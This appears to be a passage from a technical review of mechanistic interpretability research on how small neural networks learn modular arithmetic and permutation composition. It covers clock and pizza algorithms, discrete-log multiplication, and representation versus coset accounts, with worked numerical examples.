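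The saving is not automatic, because commutativity makes only the right-hand sides equal, and the matrix products R_1R_2 and R_2R_1 can still differ. For example, suppose every product in the algebra is zero, and let R_1 and R_2 be 3 × 3 matrices whose only nonzero entry is a 1, in row 1, column 2 of R_1 and in row 2, column 3 of R_2. Then R_1², R_2² and R_2R_1 are all zero, as required, but R_1R_2 has a 1 in row 1, column 3, so the fourth equation fails. That equation is redundant only if the matrices already commute, so a network would need some form of the law before it could benefit.

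The second part of the explanation is that each product in a commutative algebra can be written in two orders, (u, v) and (v, u). If a network's internal state depends only on the product, a network that answers one order correctly will also answer the other correctly. But it would also correctly answer every other pair with the same product, and for the complex numbers modulo 7, each non-zero product has 48 such ordered pairs in total. The argument applies to a network that has already learned the operation, so it doesn't explain why the network learned quickly.

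### Whether faster learning is evidence of the law

Commutativity reduces the number of different questions, because a pair has the same answer in either order. An algebra with 49 elements has 2,401 ordered pairs but only 1,225 unordered pairs. A random 20% of the ordered pairs includes at least one order of about 36% of the unordered pairs (1 − 0.8²), and a random 30% includes at least one order of about 51%. Commutativity does not in itself reduce the number of distinct answers. Addition modulo 97 is commutative and subtraction modulo 97 is not, but both have 97 answers, each of which occurs 97 times.

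Training on a + b helps a network answer b + a only if the network connects the two orders. Faster learning on a commutative operation is therefore some evidence that it does, if the operations being compared are otherwise well matched, as addition and subtraction are. But Power and colleagues trained a separate network for each operation, so the connection could be either a law the network learned specifically for + or a representation that ignores the order of the inputs.

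*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* removed swapped pairs by keeping only one order of each sum modulo 53, then raised the modulus to 75 to restore the original number of examples. Raising the modulus improved test accuracy substantially, but not to 100%. This suggests that swapped pairs do more than add examples, although the larger modulus also changed the task.

Measuring violations of the law during training would be more direct. Hwang and Park recorded the largest violation on any single example and found it consistently lower in runs that had generalised. The same measurement on the commutative-only tables could show whether the feed-forward networks connected the two orders of a pair without learning any faster, or never connected them. It would again need an equal-value control.

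### Rank and the number of non-zero constants

Notsawo and colleagues also grouped the tables by *rank*, the number of independent directions among the basis products. If the rank is 1, every product is a multiple of one vector, so there are at most seven answers. Networks took longer to generalise and had a higher test loss when the rank was 2 than when it was 1. The smaller set of answers at rank 1 could plausibly explain the faster learning, whether or not the operation is commutative. In the fastest class, the non-zero tables that truly lack an identity all have rank 1.

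Learning was also slower when more of the eight constants were non-zero. The paper calls this number "sparsity", so a higher value means a fuller table. It attributes the effect to the network seeing the raw coordinates, but the network receives only arbitrary symbols. The number of non-zero constants can't affect such a network directly, because it can change when the products don't. For example, describing the complex numbers modulo 7 with the basis 1 and 1 + i instead of 1 and i increases the number from four to five without changing any product. The number must therefore be a sign of some other difference between the operations. For instance, a table with a single non-zero constant always has rank 1.

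Networks can also generalise when an associative operation has an identity but is not commutative, a combination that requires an algebra of at least three dimensions. Notsawo and colleagues trained networks on two larger algebras of this kind, 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 and upper triangular 2 × 2 matrices modulo 5, and found delayed generalisation on both. Neither algebra had a matched commutative counterpart, so these runs don't measure how losing commutativity affects learning speed.

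*Differentiable Algebra Discovery Accelerates Grokking via a Non-Fourier Mechanism* instead keeps the operation fixed, using finite groups, and penalizes the network for breaking associativity and the identity and inverse laws. Faster learning under these penalties is evidence that the laws help a network when they are built into its training, but an ordinary network must find them from the answers alone.

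## Modular arithmetic solved with rotations

A network can satisfy every law of modular addition without learning any of them separately, by turning numbers into angles and adding them. Nanda and colleagues discovered this method in 2023 in a one-layer transformer they trained to add modulo 113, and most later work on such networks starts from their account.

### Adding by turning

The method gives each number t the angle w·t, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of full turns the angle makes as t goes from 0 to p. The network stores the angle's cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle and are called Fourier features.

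Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The token embeddings supply the two points:

3 → (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 → (−0.22, −0.97).

Attention and the feed-forward layer then combine them according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

The results are 0.62 and 0.78, the coordinates of 1. Eight steps make one full turn and one step more.

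Finally, the output matrices give every candidate c the kind of score that Huang and Li's sine network computes, which is highest for the correct answer:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

This table gives the scores for 3 + 5 at two frequencies:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
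| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough in principle to identify the correct answer, but only by a small margin. With p = 113, the correct answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answer 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores widens the margin. The network Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

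A weighted sum of five such cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing all the others lowered it by 70%. The first of these two removal results is the stronger evidence, because the second test keeps only the frequencies that fit the theory. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

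Knowing the method made it possible to track its development during training. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs, then built the rotation mechanism over the next 8,000 while test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The sudden improvement in test performance, known as grokking, therefore came after the general method had formed.

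A model can learn this method without training on swapped versions of the test pairs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained an image generator on sums modulo 23, with letters standing for numbers. They put (a, b) and (b, a) either both in the training set or both in the test set. The model still generalised almost perfectly, and its feed-forward layer contained the products in the two identities above.

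### Why the laws come for free

Swapping a and b leaves both products in the cosine identity, cos(wa)·cos(wb) and sin(wa)·sin(wb), unchanged, but exchanges the two products in the sine identity. A network that follows these formulas is therefore commutative exactly when it gives those last two products equal weight.

Nanda and colleagues measured a weight of 44.1 for both sine products at frequency 14, and the two weights also match to the printed precision at the other four frequencies. The weights of the cosine products differ slightly (44.6 and 43.6 for frequency 14), but this doesn't affect commutativity. The matching sine weights are good evidence that the trained network treats the operands alike, although smaller terms account for a few per cent of the variance.

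The number 0 corresponds to an angle of 0, whose cosine is 1 and sine is 0. Setting a = 0 in the trigonometric identities therefore gives cos(wb) and sin(wb), so the identity law holds. This could explain why Kvinge and colleagues found no sign of a special rule for 0. The method is also associative because rotations add up to the same total however they are grouped, though a network trained on pairs never has to combine three numbers.

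Hwang and Park argue the converse, that a network that has learned commutativity and associativity must arrange its embeddings on a closed helix, a loop winding through several circles at once. Their argument assumes that the numbers lie on a continuous loop. Without that assumption, the laws don't determine the geometry, since a complete look-up table obeys both laws without using circles.

### The clock and the pizza

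The identities require the network to multiply a feature of a by a feature of b. Attention can do this because the weight on one operand's vector depends on the other operand. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when attention is constant and therefore can't multiply. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and described two methods, the clock and the pizza. The clock is the method Nanda and colleagues described. The pizza starts from the same circle but averages the points for a and b.

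For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4, at a distance of 0.62 from the centre. For 2 + 6, which has the same sum, it lies in exactly the opposite direction, at a distance of 0.22. In general, all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, ignoring which side of the centre it falls. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and feed-forward layers compute absolute values easily. The resulting score is

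|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, is the pizza algorithm's weakness because it shrinks as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums. Circles with other frequencies compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the standard network's was 100%.

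The two methods lose the order of the operands at different stages. In the pizza method, later layers receive only the sum of two vectors, so the order is lost before any arithmetic begins. This is the kind of order-blind representation that Chang and colleagues designed their operators to exclude. The clock method multiplies the operands first, and its result is the same for both orders because swapping the operands gives the same products.

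Zhong and colleagues use two measures to tell the methods apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how small changes to each operand's embedding would affect a logit. If Q_c is the logit for answer c, the measure is the average, over sampled values of a, b and c, of the cosine similarity between two gradients:

cos(∂Q_c/∂E_a, ∂Q_c/∂E_b).

The pizza algorithm's logits depend only on the sum E_a + E_b, so their gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are identical and have a cosine similarity of 1. For an ideal clock with one frequency w, differentiating the score for answer c with respect to E_a and E_b gives unit vectors at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs (a, b).

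*Distance irrelevance* concerns the logit of the correct answer. Let L(a, b) be that logit. The measure is

(average over d of the standard deviation of L among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs).

In the pizza algorithm, the correct answer's logit depends almost entirely on the distance a − b, so pairs at the same distance have similar logits and the measure is low.

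| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Combined state | (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) | (E_a + E_b)/2 |
| Operation needed | multiplication | absolute value |
| Gradient symmetricity of an ideal version | 0 | 1 |
| Measured gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Measured distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Neither measure tests commutativity. An ideal clock produces identical logits for a + b and b + a even though its gradient symmetricity is 0, so low gradient symmetricity doesn't show that a network has failed to learn commutativity.

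Zhong and colleagues moved networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm by increasing the share of learned attention relative to constant attention. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Constant attention therefore favours the pizza algorithm, and it also went with faster learning of addition in the 2026 experiments. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the study's strict test for circular embeddings, and some of the rest had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves.

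### A common method behind the variants

Later work has weakened the division between clock and pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied the input to each first-layer neuron before the network sets negative values to zero. It is usually close to

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R),

where the *phases* φ_L and φ_R shift the two waves. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59: transformers with learned attention, transformers with constant attention, feed-forward networks that add the two embeddings, and feed-forward networks that receive them side by side.

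In the first three designs, the two phases were nearly equal for most neurons, so neurons of the same frequency depended only on the sum of the two points, as in the pizza. In the side-by-side design, the phases were largely unrelated, and the neurons kept all four coordinates, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Even the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock had the pizza's geometry in its first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

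A calculation shows why the phases matter so much. Suppose that neurons square their input, as in the theoretical analysis in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, and that each neuron contributes to answer c with weight cos(wc + φ_L + φ_R). If the two phases are equal in every neuron and spread evenly across neurons, the average output is

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

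If the two phases are independent, it is

½ · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Equal phases produce a factor that depends on the distance between a and b, as in the pizza algorithm, while independent phases remove it. The trained networks behaved similarly, even though they do not square their inputs. Only the side-by-side design showed almost no dependence on a − b.

The two cases also differ in how they satisfy commutativity. With equal phases, each neuron has the same value for a + b and b + a. With independent phases, swapping the operands changes the values of individual neurons but not their combined output, so a network can give perfectly commutative answers even though its first layer still encodes the operand order.

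The two transformer designs still differ in some ways. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the older measures over every combination of a, b and c, and found that neither measure always separates the designs. But the distributions of gradient symmetricity still differed strongly, and a few neurons in the learned-attention networks contained the products that a clock needs. The published clock's gradient symmetricity of 33%, where an ideal clock would average 0, also suggests a mixture. So learned attention seems to add some multiplication to a mostly pizza method.

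McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose one description for all these networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, remainders for moduli with no common factor determine any number below the product of those moduli. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

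A frequency can act like one of these remainders. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the output of a neuron with that frequency depends only on the remainder after division by 6. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup. There are no exact cosets of this kind modulo a prime such as 113, but each neuron is still active only for numbers close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the frequencies combined identify the correct one.

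This account also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed for the right answer to score clearly higher than every wrong one grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, with four random frequencies and a modulus of 113, the right answer scores 4 and there is at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores below 3.6. In the networks they trained on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies closely followed the logarithmic trend.

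### Subtraction needs the sine

Subtraction is also a rotation, but in the opposite direction for the second operand:

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) + sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a − b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) − cos(wa)·sin(wb).

The cosine is the same for a − b and b − a, but the sine changes sign. For example, 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 5 = 5 modulo 7. At frequency 1, both differences have a cosine of −0.22, while their sines are 0.97 and −0.97.

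Without the sine, a network can't distinguish a − b from b − a, however many frequencies it uses. For example, when the difference is 2 or 5 modulo 7, summing cos(w(a − b))·cos(wc) over all three frequencies gives both 2 and 5 a score of 1.25 and every other candidate −0.5. The network can find the size of the difference but not its sign, so it can answer at most 57% of the full table correctly. The same limit applies to any network that ignores input order when subtracting modulo 7.

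The geometry also explains why 0 is an identity for subtraction only on the right. Subtracting 0 from a leaves the point for a in place, while subtracting a from 0 gives the mirror image of that point.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) compared transformers trained on addition and subtraction modulo 97. Both networks learned embeddings with a few strong frequencies, and embeddings taken from one task sped up learning on the other. The subtraction network differed in its later stages, where the map from neurons to logits was strongly asymmetric. The transformers had no position embeddings and received the input as "a − b" with no equals sign. The subtraction network could presumably tell the operands apart because b came last, where a transformer normally produces its answer.

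Furuta and colleagues also froze everything in a trained network except its input and output embeddings, then trained new embeddings for it. The frozen parts of a subtraction network were hard to reuse even for subtraction, so its weights seem to work only with particular embeddings. This fits a method that must treat the two operands differently, but the experiment can't show that this made the weights hard to reuse.

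### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, shows that networks trained on multiplication appeared to lack structure because researchers were looking at the numbers in the wrong order. Furuta and colleagues had found that these networks used all frequencies about equally, without the few strong peaks seen in addition, so multiplication seemed to need a different method.

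For a prime p, the non-zero numbers are all powers of a single number g, known as a primitive root. The exponent is the *discrete logarithm*. Modulo 7, one can take g = 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents 3 and 4. The total is 7, which is 1 modulo 6, so the answer is 3¹, or 3. Multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo p is therefore addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed. The two tasks are the same for a network that receives arbitrary symbols, as with the complex numbers modulo 7.

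Nguyen trained Nanda and colleagues' architecture on multiplication modulo 113, excluding 0. Nguyen then looked for waves across the numbers twice, first in their usual order and then ordered by their discrete logarithms. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unevenly strength is spread over the frequencies, from 0 (even) to 1 (fully concentrated).

| | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
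|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embeddings | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Number theory predicts the flat spectrum. The combined strength of the cosine and sine of a single wave in the logarithm is exactly the same at every non-zero frequency in the usual order, a result that goes back to Gauss. The simplest possible solution to multiplication therefore looks like pure noise when analyzed with the frequencies suited to addition.

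A researcher has little freedom here to reorder the numbers until a pattern appears. There are 48 primitive roots modulo 113, and replacing one with another only renames the frequencies, so the number of peaks stays the same.

A transfer experiment by Furuta and colleagues independently supports the idea that addition and multiplication networks combine angles in the same way and differ only in the angle they assign to each number. Reusing an addition network's embeddings hindered learning multiplication, but reusing its frozen body with new embeddings sped learning up. The same held for transfer from multiplication to addition.

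Nguyen's evidence consists of patterns in weights and activity, and removing frequencies would be a stronger test. Of the four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), only 47 is odd. An even frequency gives c and 113 − c the same angle, because their logarithms differ by 56, half of 112. Removing frequency 47 should therefore leave a network that confuses c with 113 − c but makes few other errors. Nguyen found the same structure for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of random seeds for 113. It isn't clear what the networks trained from the other seeds learned.

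### Multiplication without inverses

When the modulus isn't prime, some non-zero numbers have neither an inverse nor a discrete logarithm. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied how transformers handle this case, mainly with the modulus 165 = 3 × 5 × 11.

They sort the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15 there are four classes:

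| Common divisor with 15 | Numbers | Identity within the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 5, 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

Each class is a group under multiplication with its own identity. Modulo 15, multiplying 3, 6, 9 or 12 by 6 leaves the number unchanged, so 6 is the local identity of that class. The local inverse of 12 is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36, which equals 6 modulo 15. The number 1 is still the identity for the whole table. Chen and colleagues propose that the network first identifies the product's class, then uses rotations within that class. A candidate c scores highest when the product multiplied by c's local inverse gives the local identity.

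The evidence is strongest for the embeddings of the largest class, the 80 numbers modulo 165 that have inverses. In this class, 8 of the 79 frequencies carry 97% of the strength. The concentration is much less striking for the multiples of 11, a class of only eight numbers in which 4 of the 7 frequencies carry 99%. The embeddings of each class also occupy fewer dimensions than random sets of the same size, and the weights in one attention head follow the boundaries between classes.

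The predicted scores explain 99% of the variance in the logits for the class containing only 55 and 110, but 71% for the 80 numbers with inverses, so a substantial part of the computation remains unexplained. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and plan to test it with ablation and activation patching.

### When a rule looks like a table

Nanda and colleagues also used frequencies to measure memorisation. During training, they removed the five key frequencies from the logits and checked how well the network still did on its training pairs. They reasoned that memorised answers would be spread over all frequencies and so would mostly survive the removal. For multiplication, the rotation method is also spread over all frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order, so someone applying the same reasoning could mistake a general rule for a memorised table.

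High accuracy on unseen questions would reveal the mistake in a fully trained network. The mistake is a greater risk partway through training, or for an operation whose structure nobody knows. A few strong frequencies are good evidence of a rule, but a flat spectrum may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong order. Sometimes no suitable order exists for the whole table. In multiplication modulo 4, for example, 2 is alone in its class and 2 × 2 = 0 lies outside it, so the class is not a group and the method of Chen and colleagues does not apply.

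Another approach is to count how many independent changes to a solution's parameters would alter its output. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) does this for two idealised ways of adding modulo p that give identical answer probabilities. A table with separate entries for every pair has p²(p − 1) such changes, while a rule that depends only on c − a − b has p − 1. For p = 113, the counts are 1,430,128 and 112. Renaming the numbers doesn't change the count. A rule that multiplies the non-zero numbers by adding their logarithms would therefore have only 111, even though its spectrum is flat when the numbers are in their usual order.

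## Composing two permutations: representations or cosets

Adding with angles works because turning by two angles gives the same result in either order. Order matters when composing permutations, so a network needs a different method. Two research teams examined the same kind of network, trained on S_5, and gave different accounts of how it works.

### Why angles are not enough

Suppose every permutation g had an angle θ(g), and composing permutations added their angles:

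θ(a·b) = θ(a) + θ(b).

If each permutation had an angle, and composing permutations added their angles, a·b and b·a would have the same angle, and the angles could distinguish at most even permutations from odd ones. Doing a swap twice changes nothing, so twice its angle must be a whole number of turns, and the angle itself must be 0 or half a turn. All swaps must also have the same angle, because for any two swaps s and t, some permutation x gives t = x·s·x⁻¹, and the angles of x and x⁻¹ cancel. Since every permutation is a series of swaps, either all permutations have angle 0, or even ones have angle 0 and odd ones have an angle of half a turn.

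An angle can therefore carry only the parity of a permutation. Parity is easy to combine, since two permutations of the same parity have an even product and a mixed pair has an odd one. But half of the 120 permutations in S_5 are even, so parity narrows 120 candidates to 60 and no further. (It is also a tempting shortcut in long products.)

### Matrices that keep the order

Order matters when multiplying matrices, as it does when composing permutations. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(a·b) = ρ(a)ρ(b). It is *irreducible* if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into the same pattern of smaller blocks.

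S_3 can be represented by the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. They all leave the direction (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so they split into a 1 × 1 block that is always 1 and a 2 × 2 block. The 2 × 2 block is irreducible and represents the six permutations as the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. In the table, s swaps the first two places, t swaps the last two, and a·b means a first, then b.

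| Permutation | ABC becomes | Matrix, row by row | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity | ABC | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |
| s | BAC | (1, 0), (0, −1) | 0 |
| t | ACB | (−1/2, √3/2), (√3/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| s·t·s | CBA | (−1/2, −√3/2), (−√3/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| s·t | BCA | (−1/2, √3/2), (−√3/2, −1/2) | −1 |
| t·s | CAB | (−1/2, −√3/2), (√3/2, −1/2) | −1 |

The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of ρ(g) is called the *character* of g, written χ(g). It doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates and is the same for all elements of a conjugacy class.

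### Scoring candidates by their character

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose the elements of any finite group in three steps:

1. Convert a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(a·b).
3. Give each candidate c the score χ(a·b·c⁻¹), which is the trace of ρ(a·b)ρ(c⁻¹).

The correct answer, c = a·b, scores highest because it makes g = a·b·c⁻¹ the identity, which gives ρ(g) its largest possible trace. Composing g with itself enough times gives the identity, so every eigenvalue of ρ(g) has absolute value 1. The trace of a d × d matrix is the sum of its d eigenvalues, so the trace of ρ(g) can't exceed d. It equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1, which makes ρ(g) the identity matrix. The correct answer is the only candidate that reaches this maximum if the representation is *faithful*, meaning that different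 elements have different matrices.

Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations in a plane and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the rotation method.

A one-dimensional representation can't distinguish a·b from b·a. Its matrices are single numbers, which commute, so

χ(a·b·c⁻¹) = ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) = ρ(b)ρ(a)ρ(c⁻¹) = χ(b·a·c⁻¹).

Every candidate gets the same score for both orders, and adding more one-dimensional representations doesn't help. S_3 and S_5 have only two each. One assigns 1 to everything, and the other assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The two-dimensional representation of S_3 does separate the orders:

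| Candidate c | ABC | BAC | ACB | CBA | BCA | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity score, either order | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional score for s·t | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Two-dimensional score for t·s | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The irreducible representations of S_5 have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the four-dimensional ones, the *standard* representation, comes from the 5 × 5 shuffling matrices in the same way. The trace of a shuffling matrix is the number of places it leaves unchanged, and the standard character is that number minus 1. A candidate's score is therefore the number of places where it agrees with a·b, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer one swap away from it scores 2.

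An answer that is wrong by one swap has the wrong parity. Adding half the parity score therefore raises the right answer's score to 4.5 and lowers the score of answers wrong by one swap to 1.5, so the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 2 to 3.

### What the trained network contained

Chughtai and colleagues tested their account on a feed-forward network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on 40% of the products in S_5. The network has separate embeddings for the left and right permutations, so it can distinguish their order from the start.

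The standard and parity characters together explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and the other characters contributed nothing. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, the number required for one 4 × 4 matrix and one parity value. Removing the standard character from the logits raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.23, well above the 4.79 of a network that assigns equal probability to all 120 answers. Removing the parity character raised the loss only to 0.0006.

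The second step, the multiplication, is the weak point. For parity, the method is visible in the neurons. If x and y are each 1 or −1, then

|x + y| − |x − y| = 2xy,

and each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. In the neurons for the standard representation, however, the entries of ρ(a·b) account for only 11% of the variance, while the separate entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) account for 77%. The 11% is essential, since deleting it raised the loss to 7.55. But Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the neurons produce it.

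### Neurons that respond to cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S_5 and 100 larger ones on S_6. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, and that permutations in the same coset gave the same value. For example, the 24 permutations in S_5 that move the item in place 5 to place 1 form a coset. S_5 has 25 such sets, one for each choice of starting and final place.

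One of their example neurons tests whether the product belongs to such a set. To move an item from place 5 to place 1, the permutation carried out first must move it to some place k, and the second must move the item in place k to place 1. The neuron adds one number from each permutation:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first permutation moves 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
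| The second permutation moves k to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when both permutations have the same k. If the first moves the item to place 4 and the second brings the item in place 2 to place 1, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron fires. This means the product does not move the item from place 5 to place 1. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a second neuron with the opposite signs covers those cases. The output layer then gives higher scores to the candidates outside the set. Together, the neurons for all 25 sets identify the product without multiplying two matrices.

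The neuron responds to different properties of the two permutations, namely where the first sends place 5 and what the second brings to place 1. Accordingly, swapping the left and right embeddings cut accuracy to about 1%.

Over 99% of the neurons fitted the cosets of some subgroup at least loosely, and most fitted almost perfectly. Removing the few that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S_5 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if all that matters is whether the two contributions sum to zero.

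Stander and colleagues found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for parity. They also point out that subgroups and representations don't match one to one, since S_5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations. Neurons for one kind of subgroup relied on different representations in different runs. Under the representation account, these would count as different circuits, though they behaved identically.

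### Why the same weights fit both accounts

The two methods can give scores that differ only by a constant. For each place where a candidate agrees with a·b, the two permutations share one of the 25 cosets, so the number of shared cosets is the number of agreeing places, which equals the standard character plus 1. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the output probabilities, so a network that counts cosets would give the same answers, with the same confidence, as one that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices. The match between logits and characters and the damage from removing the standard character therefore support both accounts equally.

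Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two accounts describe different aspects of the same neurons. In the standard representation of S_5, there are five evenly spaced vectors that every matrix merely rearranges, much as the symmetries of a triangle rearrange its three corners. Wu and colleagues call such a collection a ρ-set. A neuron's input from the left permutation x has the form

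b·ρ(x)a,

where b is one of the five vectors and a is another fixed vector. This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as the representation account requires. It also takes at most five values, because ρ(x) can only exchange b for another of the five, and each value corresponds to a coset. Wu and colleagues prove that an input can be tied to both a single representation and cosets only if it has this form.

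They also show how the neurons work together. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors from the set. Let v_1, …, v_5 be the five values that a gives, and let π = x⁻¹·c·y⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = x·y. For the standard representation, their formula simplifies to

score(c) = constant − Σ_j max(0, v_π(j) − v_j).

The right answer leaves all five values in place and loses no points. If the five values are all different, every wrong answer raises at least one of them and loses points.

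This score is close to the character but not equal to it. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, exchanging 4 and 2 lowers a candidate's score by 2 points, while exchanging 4 and −4 lowers it by 8. The character falls by the same amount in both cases. Averaging the score over every way of assigning the five values removes this difference. A network usually contains several circuits with different values, so its logits should resemble characters without matching them exactly. That may account for some of the 15% of variance that Chughtai and colleagues' characters did not explain.

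The formula also explains an odd result that Stander and colleagues counted against the representation account. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. In a complete circuit, the values rise by as much in total as they fall, so the absolute value exactly doubles every difference between scores. If N wrong answers trail the right one by a margin m, the loss is about N·e^(−m), and doubling m turns a loss L into L²/N. With ten such answers, one for each possible swap, 2 × 10⁻⁶ would become 4 × 10⁻¹³. A match this close must be partly luck, but the size of the fall is expected.

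Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that their networks learned the standard representation much more often than the other four-dimensional one, whose matrices are the same except for a sign change for odd permutations. The size of the ρ-set also explains this difference. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 of the network's 128 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

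### Testing an explanation by proving accuracy

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence for the coset account. Wu and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. To pass it, an explanation must make it possible to prove that a network is accurate without trying every question.

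Their program builds an idealised network from perfect circuits. The idealised scores depend on x, y and c only through x⁻¹·c·y⁻¹, so the right answer leads by the same margin on every question, and checking one question is enough. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. On any question where the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must be right.

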